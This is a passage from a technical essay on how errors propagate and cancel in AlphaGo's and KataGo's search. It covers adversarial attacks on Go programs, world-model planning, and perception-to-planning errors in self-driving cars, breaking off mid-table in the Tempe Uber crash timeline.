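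The bonus lets the search correct a poor ranking by the policy network, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the network gives a third move a probability of 1 in 10,000. After 100 visits to the position, its bonus is 0.005. If the search treats an untried move as even, with Q = 0, the bonus reaches A's average of 0.10 only after 40,000 visits to the position.

In the *expansion* step, AlphaGo added a position to the tree once more than about 40 simulations had included the move leading to it. The supervised policy network then evaluated that position once, and its outputs became the P values for the next moves. A simpler formula, called the tree policy, supplied temporary values until the network had finished.

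In the *evaluation* step, the simulation has reached the edge of the tree, at a position called a leaf. AlphaGo evaluated the leaf in two ways. The value network gave an estimate, v, and the rollout policy played one game from the leaf to the end, with a result, z, of +1 or −1. The program mixed the two:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gave the value network's output and the rollout's result equal weight. If the value network outputs 0.4, equivalent to a 70% chance of winning, and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the leaf's value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3.

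Finally, *backup* carries this value to every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Each move's visit count rises by one, and its Q becomes the average over all simulations that passed through it. If a move had nine visits and an average of 0.10, a new value of −0.3 would lower the average to 0.06. One bad evaluation therefore has little effect on the Q of a move with many visits.

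When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the most visited move, which was not always the one with the highest average evaluation. A move with few visits can have a high average through luck, but a move gets many visits only if its evaluations stay high.

### What the accuracy figures measure

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs in DeepMind's tournament. The product rule would greatly underestimate this performance if the policy network's 57.0% were used as the success rate for each move. Each player makes about 75 moves in an average game. If AlphaGo had a 57.0% chance of success on each move and needed all 75 to succeed, it would get through fewer than one game in 10¹⁸ without a failure.

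The calculation fails because agreement with experts measures resemblance to human play. Many positions have several good moves, and the expert may have played a bad one, so the network can disagree with the expert without making a mistake. Real mistakes also vary in severity, from losing the game to losing a single point that doesn't affect the result. AlphaGo also did not have to play the network's first choice, because the search received a probability for every move. If the best move ranked third with a probability of 0.10, the search could still find it.

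Later programs showed that play can be stronger without matching professionals' moves more often. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, its network matched professionals' moves 49.0% of the time. A network of the same design trained on human games matched them 54.3% of the time, but the program built on it played worse. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *ELF OpenGo* when they rebuilt a later version of the program. Agreement with professionals leveled off at about 46% within the first tenth of training, while playing strength kept rising.

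Policy networks' rates of agreement with expert moves are still informative when the networks are otherwise alike. When Silver and colleagues tested policy networks from different stages of training inside AlphaGo, small gains in agreement went with large gains in the program's win rate. An engineer can use the agreement rate to help choose between two similar networks, but not to predict how often the whole system will fail.

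The value network's error of 0.234 is also hard to convert into a failure rate. It is the average squared difference between estimates and results, and some of that difference is unavoidable. If one side wins 70% of games from a position, a correct estimate of 70% still differs from the result of each game, which is always a win or a loss. The scale is also uncertain. With results of +1 and −1, as the 2016 paper defines them, a network that rated every position even would have an error of 1. The AlphaGo Zero paper divides squared errors by four, which makes that baseline 0.25, and lists the older network's errors of 0.19 and 0.37 beside its own figures. If 0.234 is also on the smaller scale, the network was only slightly better than the baseline on those positions.

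### Removing one component at a time

Silver and colleagues measured what each component contributed by playing versions of AlphaGo against each other and against other programs. Each version had five seconds per move on the same hardware. They reported strength as an Elo rating, a scale on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
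|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| No value network | Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| No rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No policy network | No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| Value network only | No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Policy network only, without search | Yes | No | No | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points. This figure understates the network's importance, because the versions without it still used the tree policy to rank moves. Removing rollouts lowered the rating by 713 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The 474-point drop is a net loss, because removing the value network freed its six graphics processors (GPUs) for the policy network, which had only two in the full system.

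The strongest commercial program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929. AlphaGo was rated higher than that even with any one of these three components removed, whereas a chain that needed every component would have stopped working.

The ratings also suggest that the value network and rollouts could partly substitute for each other. Removing only the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, and removing only the rollouts lowered it by 713, a total of 1,187. Without either, AlphaGo could not evaluate positions and could only play the policy network's choice, which lowered its rating by 1,373 points. Some of the loss beyond 1,187 points must come from the missing search.

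An Elo rating summarizes many games in one number, and it doesn't predict every pairing well. The version without the value network rated 239 points above the version without rollouts, which implies it should win about 80% of their games, but it won 61%.

### Why two flawed evaluators beat one

The best mixture gave the value network and the rollouts equal weight, and it won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one of them. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two were complementary. Both were used to predict the winner, but their errors had different causes.

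The value network was trained on games played by the reinforcement-learned network, so it estimated the result of games between strong players. Its estimate used only the current position, however, and could miss a detail that decided the game. A rollout played the game to the end and counted the territory on the final board exactly, but both sides played badly. If a group of stones could survive only through one precise reply, the rollout policy might usually miss it and lose the group.

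Rollouts with the reinforcement-learned network would have combined strong play with exact scoring, but they were far too slow. The value network was nearly as accurate and used 15,000 times less computation.

The benefit of averaging depends on how much the errors overlap. Suppose two evaluators have errors of the same typical size, s, that average out to zero, and let r be the correlation between them. The typical error of their average is

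s × √((1 + r) / 2)

If the two evaluators' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging their evaluations reduces the typical error by 29%. The reduction is 13% at r = 0.5, and there is none at r = 1. Silver and colleagues did not publish this correlation, but inferred from the games that the errors were complementary. The games are reasonable evidence for this, since an average of two evaluators with identical errors would have been unlikely to win so often.

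### When a better component made AlphaGo worse

AlphaGo played better when the supervised policy network guided its search, even though the reinforcement-learned policy network beat the supervised one in more than 80% of games. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because human players choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the way the search uses the network. While a network playing alone has to put the best move first, one guiding a search has to avoid giving any good move a probability so low that the search ignores it.

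The stronger network was still useful for generating training data. A value network trained on its games worked better inside AlphaGo than one trained on the supervised network's games. Predicting results calls for strong play, and a narrow choice of moves does less harm in that task.

Another attempt to improve the policy network failed because it took too much time. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so each position has eight equivalent orientations. The network's outputs varied a little between them, so averaging over several orientations reduced its errors. Silver and colleagues tried this with a network that had 256 filters (pattern detectors) in each layer, and also tested networks of different sizes. The opponent was always the 192-filter network that AlphaGo used in its match, either playing alone or inside AlphaGo's search.

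| Policy network | Agreement with experts | Wins playing alone | Wins inside AlphaGo | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, 2 orientations | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 256 filters, 4 orientations | 56.9% | 69% | 14% | 27.6 ms |
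| 256 filters, 8 orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

Averaging over all eight orientations raised the network's accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0% but cut AlphaGo's win rate from 55% to 5%. Averaging slowed each evaluation from 7.1 to 55.3 milliseconds, so one processor could run only about 90 evaluations in five seconds instead of about 700. The smallest network won only 36% of its games when playing alone, but inside AlphaGo its speed made up for its weaker choices.

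The well-known figure of 57.0% therefore comes from a configuration that would have made the program play far worse, while the version used in matches scored 55.4%. AlphaGo got some of the benefit of averaging over orientations with less computation by evaluating each position in one randomly chosen orientation. Because the search averages over many positions, errors tied to a particular orientation tended to cancel.

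With one GPU instead of eight, the full system's rating fell from 2890 to 2181, almost exactly its rating with eight GPUs and no rollouts. A component's speed can therefore affect the whole system as much as its accuracy does, at least under a time limit.

### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match in Seoul. This version had larger networks, and its value network had learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo's loss in game 4 is its best-known failure.

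AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's match report, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. Lee then wedged a stone between Black's stones in the center at move 78. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

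DeepMind was less sure about the cause. The Korean technology site beSUCCESS quoted David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that the program learned from self-play and that it was hard to know where the "holes in its knowledge" would be. In June, Huang showed a slide about the game with two possible explanations, both with question marks. The answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network may have had a weakness, perhaps because its training data contained too few similar positions. According to the notes in wineandgolover's thread, Huang also said that the latest version played the position correctly, apparently mostly because of more training.

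The American professional Michael Redmond reviewed the game with DeepMind's researchers and became convinced that move 78 did not work, as Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. Solomon, a strong amateur, argued in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that AlphaGo had a better reply one point away from the one it chose. If they are right, AlphaGo still had a good position after move 78 and lost it with its own reply.

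Another player in the thread suggested that AlphaGo had searched the position too little. This fits the published algorithm, which keeps only the part of the search tree below the move the opponent plays. AlphaGo therefore starts its turn with a lot of analysis already done after an expected move, but with very little after a move to which the policy network gave almost no probability. A third player doubted that extra time on move 79 would have helped, because the estimate stayed high until move 87. The doubt seems justified, since AlphaGo ran a new search on each of its three turns in between.

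On most positions, one component could make up for another's mistake, but several seem to have failed together here. The policy network gave Lee's move very little probability, the value network overestimated AlphaGo's chances, and the search did not correct either error in time. The rollouts' role is unclear because Hassabis's figures covered only the value network.

A plausible reason is that DeepMind trained this version's value network on games that AlphaGo played against itself. A move that AlphaGo considered very unlikely would also have been rare in those games, so the same gap could have caused errors in both networks, which would make the errors correlated.

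When AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning stayed steady after a strange move, it could be hard to tell during the game whether the move was a mistake. In game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its own stones die, and it looked like another blunder. Fan Hui, who was by then advising DeepMind, checked the program's data and found that its estimate had barely changed. In his commentary *Game 5*, he concluded that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game 4. But the estimate had also stayed steady after the mistake in game 4. The rest of game 5 is better evidence for his conclusion, because the estimate rose above 70% by move 68 and reached 86% by move 106, and AlphaGo won.

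### Merging the policy and value networks

AlphaGo Zero's merged network had two outputs, a set of move probabilities and a prediction of the winner. The program also dropped rollouts and gave the search a larger role. In the 2016 system, DeepMind finished training the networks before putting them into the search. AlphaGo Zero used the search to train the network. Starting from random play, it ran 1,600 simulations for each move and recorded how often the search had visited each option. Training then adjusted the network to minimize

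(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty for large weights

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. The second term sums over the legal moves, where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. This term is smallest when p matches π. The network thus learned to predict the search's output, which gave the next search a better starting point. This is a form of joint training, because the network learned from the search it helped guide.

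AlphaGo Zero differed from its predecessors in many ways, so Silver and colleagues ran a separate experiment in their AlphaGo Zero paper to isolate the effect of merging the policy and value networks. They trained four sets of networks on the same two million self-play games. Two sets kept policy and value in separate networks, and two combined them in one. Within each pair, one set used the older network design and the other used a newer one called a residual network. They then ran each set with the same search, allowing five seconds per move.

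Combining the policy and value networks into one slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction, the usual measure of a policy network. But it also reduced the value error and raised the program's strength by around 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games against the version with separate networks. Switching to a residual network added a similar amount of strength.

Silver and colleagues gave two reasons why merging the networks helped. A single network produces both outputs in one pass, which leaves time for more simulations. The more important reason, in their view, was that learning two tasks pushes the network toward features that are useful for both. The game results alone can't separate these effects, because the programs played under time limits. The merged network's lower value error supports the second reason, since speed alone would not make its predictions more accurate.

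Merging the networks may also have had a drawback that the experiment did not measure. Two outputs that depend on the same internal features are likely to be wrong about the same positions. Dropping rollouts also removed an evaluator that made different kinds of mistakes. Even so, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, so the benefit of smaller errors evidently outweighed any loss of variety in them.

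AlphaGo Zero still needed search to reach its full strength. Its final rating was 5185, but its network alone, always playing the move it ranked highest, was rated 3055. That was still close to the 3144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which used search and ran on 176 GPUs.

Simplifying the system had a small drawback in how it handled ladders. A *ladder* is a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the capture works. In the 2016 system, a hand-written routine read ladders and passed the results to the networks as part of their input. AlphaGo Zero had no such routine and learned ladders late, although human beginners learn them early. Tian and colleagues tested their own version on 100 ladder positions, and it still made mistakes at the end of training. Raising the number of simulations from 1,600 to 6,400 per move reduced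 the mistakes but did not eliminate them. An earlier model of theirs had similar weaknesses, and its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly in games against four top professionals, but it won all 20 games.

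## When search corrects a network's errors and when it magnifies them

Tian and colleagues' Go program made fewer ladder mistakes when it searched more, but still made some. Search averages a network's evaluations, which tends to cancel errors, but it also chooses the moves with the best averages, which favors moves that the network has overrated.

### Averaging and choosing

Suppose a search averages n evaluations whose errors have a typical size s and average out to zero, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The typical error of the average is

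s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

For n = 2, this is the formula given earlier for AlphaGo's two evaluators. If the errors are uncorrelated, 100 evaluations reduce the typical error to a tenth of s. If r = 0.25, they reduce it only to about half of s, and more evaluations cannot bring it below half. Positions in one branch of a search tree share most of their stones, so a network that misjudges one will often misjudge the rest in the same way.

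Choosing the move with the highest estimate favors moves the network has overestimated. Suppose ten moves each give a 50% chance of winning, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 57.7%, or about 62.5% with 100 such moves. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. If the moves really are equal, it only makes the program overconfident. But the program can lose games when it overestimates a bad move enough to choose it over a good one.

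AlphaGo used a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its tree one simulation at a time. This gives some protection against choosing moves that the network overrates. An overrated move attracts more simulations, which evaluate later positions, and the move's average value falls if the network judges those positions correctly. If the network makes the same mistake in all of them, the move stays overrated.

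### A small tree

Suppose every position in a game has two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A program looks one move ahead with an evaluator that has a 10% chance of misjudging each position, independently of the others.

If both moves lose, the program wrongly judges the position to be won whenever it misjudges at least one of the two resulting positions, which has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, chance of happening. If exactly one move wins, the program wrongly judges the position to be lost only when it misjudges the position after the winning move and correctly judges the other, which has a 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, chance. Evaluating the position directly would have given an error rate of 10% in both cases, so looking ahead nearly doubles the error rate in the first case and barely reduces it in the second.

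In a deeper search, these error rates become the inputs to the next level up. Let a be the share of lost positions judged to be won, and b the share of won positions judged to be lost. If each won position has exactly one winning move, adding a level changes the rates to

- 1 − (1 − b)² for lost positions,
- a × (1 − b) for won positions.

If both moves win in every won position, the formula for lost positions stays the same, but the error rate for won positions becomes a², because the program has to misjudge both moves to get the position wrong.

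| Levels searched | One winning move: lost positions misjudged | One winning move: won positions misjudged | Both moves win: lost positions misjudged | Both moves win: won positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 27.1% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 34.8% | 37.8% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

As the search goes deeper, the same evaluator produces steadily worse judgments in one game and almost perfect ones in the other. In the first game, a single move can always reverse the result, so a few misjudged positions deep in the tree are enough to spoil the judgment at the top. The second game's result stays the same throughout a branch, so the search in effect measures the same fact many times.

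### Lookahead pathology

In *lookahead pathology*, a deeper search leads to worse decisions. Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered and analyzed it in the early 1980s in artificial board-splitting games. The programs used minimax search, which passes the value of the best available move up the tree because it assumes each player will pick that move. In the standard version, the final positions are set as wins or losses independently of each other, so neighboring positions have no more in common than distant ones.

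In a real game like chess, by contrast, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after most reasonable moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews the later work on why the problem mostly doesn't occur in real games. In some artificial games, correlation between the values of sibling positions was enough to eliminate it. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the problem was worst when each position had many possible moves, neighboring positions had little similarity, and the evaluator could output only a few distinct values. They found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread.

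Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether it could also affect Monte Carlo tree search. They built artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*. Every won position has at least one winning move, and the critical rate is the chance that any other move gives up the win. The two games in the table above have critical rates of 1 and 0. Chess has both kinds of position. The researchers used the engine Stockfish to judge about 20,000 positions in each of several samples. In 40–50% of positions, more than nine-tenths of the alternative moves changed the result. Later in the game, most positions had rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

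Their theorem concerns UCT, the most popular version of Monte Carlo tree search, which adds an exploration bonus of c × √(log(visits to the position) / visits to the move). In a game with a critical rate of 1, a UCT search of N positions is pathological if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

This holds even if the evaluator is perfect. A bonus that large forces the search to spread its simulations evenly, and UCT averages all the results, including those from moves no sensible player would make. With two moves per position, the share of won positions two levels below a winning move differs from the share below a losing move by 25 percentage points. The difference shrinks to about 6 points after four levels and 1.6 after six, so the two moves' averages become almost impossible to tell apart as the tree grows.

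For N = 10,000, the theorem requires c to be about 233,000, which no practical program would use. In experiments, however, the problem appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and increased the search from 10 to 100,000 simulations. With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator they tried. At a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. The simulated evaluator drew its error for each position separately, and the search had no policy network to rule out bad moves, so these results show that more search can worsen decisions, but not how often it does so in Go.

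In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) looked for the effect in real Go positions. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Husna and Müller gave it endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve, so they knew every winning move. On 22 hard puzzles, a strong KataGo network playing without search found a winning move 58.2% of the time, and a search of 100 visits (simulations) raised this to 73.6%. As they doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then started to fall.

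In one puzzle, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so the search could not separate them from the winning ones. Each of the 22 puzzles accounts for 4.5 points of the success rate, so its decline may be partly chance. But the switch is clear evidence that more search can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

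### An error that search could not remove

The main test of how well search corrects a serious error comes from attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

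The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With passing defense | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | With passing defense | 1,052 | 95.7% |
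| 4,096 visits | Standard | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Standard | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Standard | 50 | 72% |

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as much, cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The passing defense, a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from ending the game too early, makes little difference here, so the standard version gives the fairest comparison.

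Search helps so little because the network makes the same error across much of the search tree. hexahedron, a poster on a Go forum, explained that programs of this type seem to learn a wrong method for judging groups that loop back on themselves, and that the programs ELF and Leela Zero had the same trouble. Thousands of positions in the tree contain the same looped group, so averaging their evaluations does not cancel the error. Search can correct it only by reaching the capture itself, where the rules of the game, rather than the network's evaluation, determine the result.

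By contrast, Wang and colleagues' earlier attack, which led to the passing defense, tricked KataGo into passing when it was behind on the official score. The game ends if both players pass, so KataGo was only two moves from losing. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% once KataGo used eight visits per move. A version of the adversary that used more computation to simulate KataGo's search as well as its network still won 88%, so eight visits did not fully solve the problem.

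Distance may not be the full explanation. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a web post about later attacks, suggested that the network might also give the key moves such low probabilities that the search hardly ever tries them. This resembles one explanation of AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in game 4.

### Training the error away

Training might remove a shared error that search cannot. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

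*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-built positions, which continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a new program that used a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks in earlier programs. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighborhoods of the board, which might make a large ring of stones hard to recognize.

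| Defense | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, from a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
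| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, from a fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two defenses that used adversarial training worked well against the attacks they had been trained on, but all three programs lost to new attacks. The new rings differed from the old in size, shape or contents, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. The networks had evidently learned to recognize particular rings rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the convolutional design was not the cause, which left learning from self-play as the likely one. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters a position that all the copies misjudge.

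The nine rounds of training made search more useful. Against the trained program, the long-ring attack almost always failed at 4,096 visits, while the original attack still worked against the undefended program at 10 million visits. When a network judges at least some of the positions correctly, search can use those judgments to correct its errors on others.

In July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. In late August, they began using these networks to generate training games. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect the new design alone to fix the ring problem. Training a network to remove some errors can also make it less accurate elsewhere. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network that was trained for months on 9 × 9 boards, including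 many positions that the main networks badly misjudged. It became one of the strongest networks for that size but lost the ability to evaluate positions on other sizes.

Human professionals need help to beat these programs in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against KataGo 2–1. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won the final game by 11.5 points by taking territory and avoiding fights, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). Winning this way has little to do with the ring attack. A member of Wang and colleagues' team, who learned that attack from game records, beat a top KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

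### Measuring what evaluation errors cost

In the KataGo attacks, an opponent deliberately sought out a network's errors. A search might also find such errors on its own, because it looks for high values. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, measured the damage this does in Heroes of the Storm, an online game for two teams of five. Before a match, the teams take turns banning and picking characters from a pool of 90. The researchers trained a value function on 1.94 million of these drafts to predict the winner, and used Monte Carlo tree search to pick teams with it. The function correctly predicted the winner of about 57% of matches, a large edge in a balanced game.

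The search often picked combinations of characters that people rarely used. In 63% of its teams, some trio had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the data, compared with 5% of human teams. On 260,539 later matches, the value function was no worse on rare human teams than on common ones, even though it had less data on the rare ones. Its predictions did show the optimizer's curse. Among the 10% of human teams whose combinations the function rated most highly, actual results fell short of the predictions by about 1.4 percentage points, whether the teams were rare or common.

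Nobody can measure the true strength of an unplayed team from real matches, so Segan and colleagues used the same data to build simulated worlds in which every team has a known chance of winning. They ran the search with the learned value function and again with the true values, changing nothing else. In the main setting, the value function's errors lowered the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.6.

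The errors made the search miss better teams, but the search did not systematically overrate the teams it chose. When the researchers trained a new value function inside a simulated world, its estimates for the search's teams averaged 0.6 points below the truth, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above.

Forbidding the search from creating rare trios lowered performance by 2.6 points, more than the errors themselves did. Many of the forbidden teams were good. Training the policy under the same restriction reduced the drop to about 1.1 points.

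A small flaw in the training data was enough to make search harmful. In one test, the value function's input statistics for each training match included that match's own result, which made the function overconfident. Searching with it raised its own scores for the chosen teams, but independently trained models gave those teams lower scores.

### Searching with a learned model of the world

A Go program can compute exactly what position each move leads to, so only its evaluations can be wrong. A robot or a video-game player usually has no exact rules for what its actions will do. It can instead use a *world model*, a learned component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned world models for Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its search runs entirely on predicted states and uses three parts. One turns the board or screen into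 an internal list of numbers. Another predicts how that list will change after an action and what reward will follow. The third supplies move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaGo Zero.

Here a rollout is an imagined sequence of states, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. Errors grow as in the chains described earlier. If each step adds an error of at most d and has a gain of at most g, the error after h steps is at most

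d × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(h−1))

With d = 1 and g = 1.2, the limit is 7.4 after five steps, 26 after ten and 187 after twenty. In practice d may also rise, because the model learned from real states and its predictions resemble them less and less. The search also favors plans whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so the optimizer's curse applies to the world model as much as to the value function.

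Looking ahead still helps because it makes the program rely less on the value function. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) proved this in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* for tasks in which later rewards count for less. If the value function's error is at most ε, a suitable search with n simulations has an error of at most δ × ε plus sampling noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where δ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree. They assume that the simulations follow the real environment.

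A made-up example combines both effects. Suppose the value function can be off by 20 points, each further step reduces the weight of the future by 10%, and an error of 1 in the predicted state shifts its value by 1 point. Ignoring errors in the predicted rewards, the largest possible error is:

| Steps ahead | Exact model | Learned model (d = 1, g = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 16.6 |
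| 8 | 8.6 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 25.1 |

Looking further ahead always helps with an exact model, but with the learned one the best depth is eight steps, and looking twenty steps ahead is worse than not looking ahead at all. Developers therefore often keep imagined rollouts short and use a value function to estimate the rest. Longer rollouts would make sense with a more accurate model or a weaker value function.

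How much search helps differs a great deal between tasks. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to about 100 times the search time it had used in training, and did about as well as with an exact simulator. In Atari games, the gains from search were much smaller and leveled off at around 100 simulations per move. DeepMind suggested that this might be because the model was less accurate in Atari.

A model that is accurate on past data may still be inaccurate on the options a search selects. Segan and colleagues tested this in 2026 with the statistical model behind their simulated worlds. They generated match results from one world, refitted the model to those results and checked its 90% intervals against the known true values. The intervals contained the true value for 89–90% of human teams, but for only 63–89% of teams chosen by a search. The same weakness makes their estimate of 1.6 points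 less certain than its interval suggests.

Wang and colleagues' adversary also depended on an imperfect model, because its search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network alone and ignored the search KataGo would run before moving. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and further search did not help and may have hurt. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that its strategy does not require looking far ahead, but errors in the predicted replies could also explain the result. When the adversary played Leela Zero and ELF while still predicting KataGo's moves, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. Those programs may also be harder to trap, so the wrong predictions may not fully explain the low win rates.

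## Errors passed from perception to planning in self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to estimate where everything around it is before it can plan, whereas a Go program knows the board position exactly. The usual modular design has five stages. *Detection* finds objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). *Tracking* links detections of the same object over time, *prediction* estimates where each object will go, and *planning* chooses a path for the car. *Control* turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some information is lost each time one stage passes its output to the next.

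| Stage | What it passes on | What the next stage doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box for each object, with its position, size, heading and class | The sensor data, and detections with low confidence |
| Tracking | Each object's speed and past positions | Other ways of linking the detections |
| Prediction | Likely paths for each object | Less likely paths |
| Planning | A path and speed for the car | The plans it rejected |

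Perception systems differ in which component estimates speed. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared three systems in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. In one, the detector passes on boxes without speeds, and a tracker called AB3DMOT works out each speed from successive positions. If the tracker mistakes two different cars for one, it will also get the speed wrong. The other two systems, CenterPoint and BEVFusion, estimate speed directly from sensor data.

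Engineers can score a later stage against its own input or against the real world. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems, scores later stages against their input. It counts a planning error when the planned path collides with an object that the earlier stages detected, and a control error when the car departs from the plan. By this measure, a planner that sets a path into a pedestrian the earlier stages missed has made no error. The product rule requires scores of this kind because they exclude errors inherited from earlier stages.

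### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct what its software did. The car was a Volvo XC90 with one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no faults during the trip.

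| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
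| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking |
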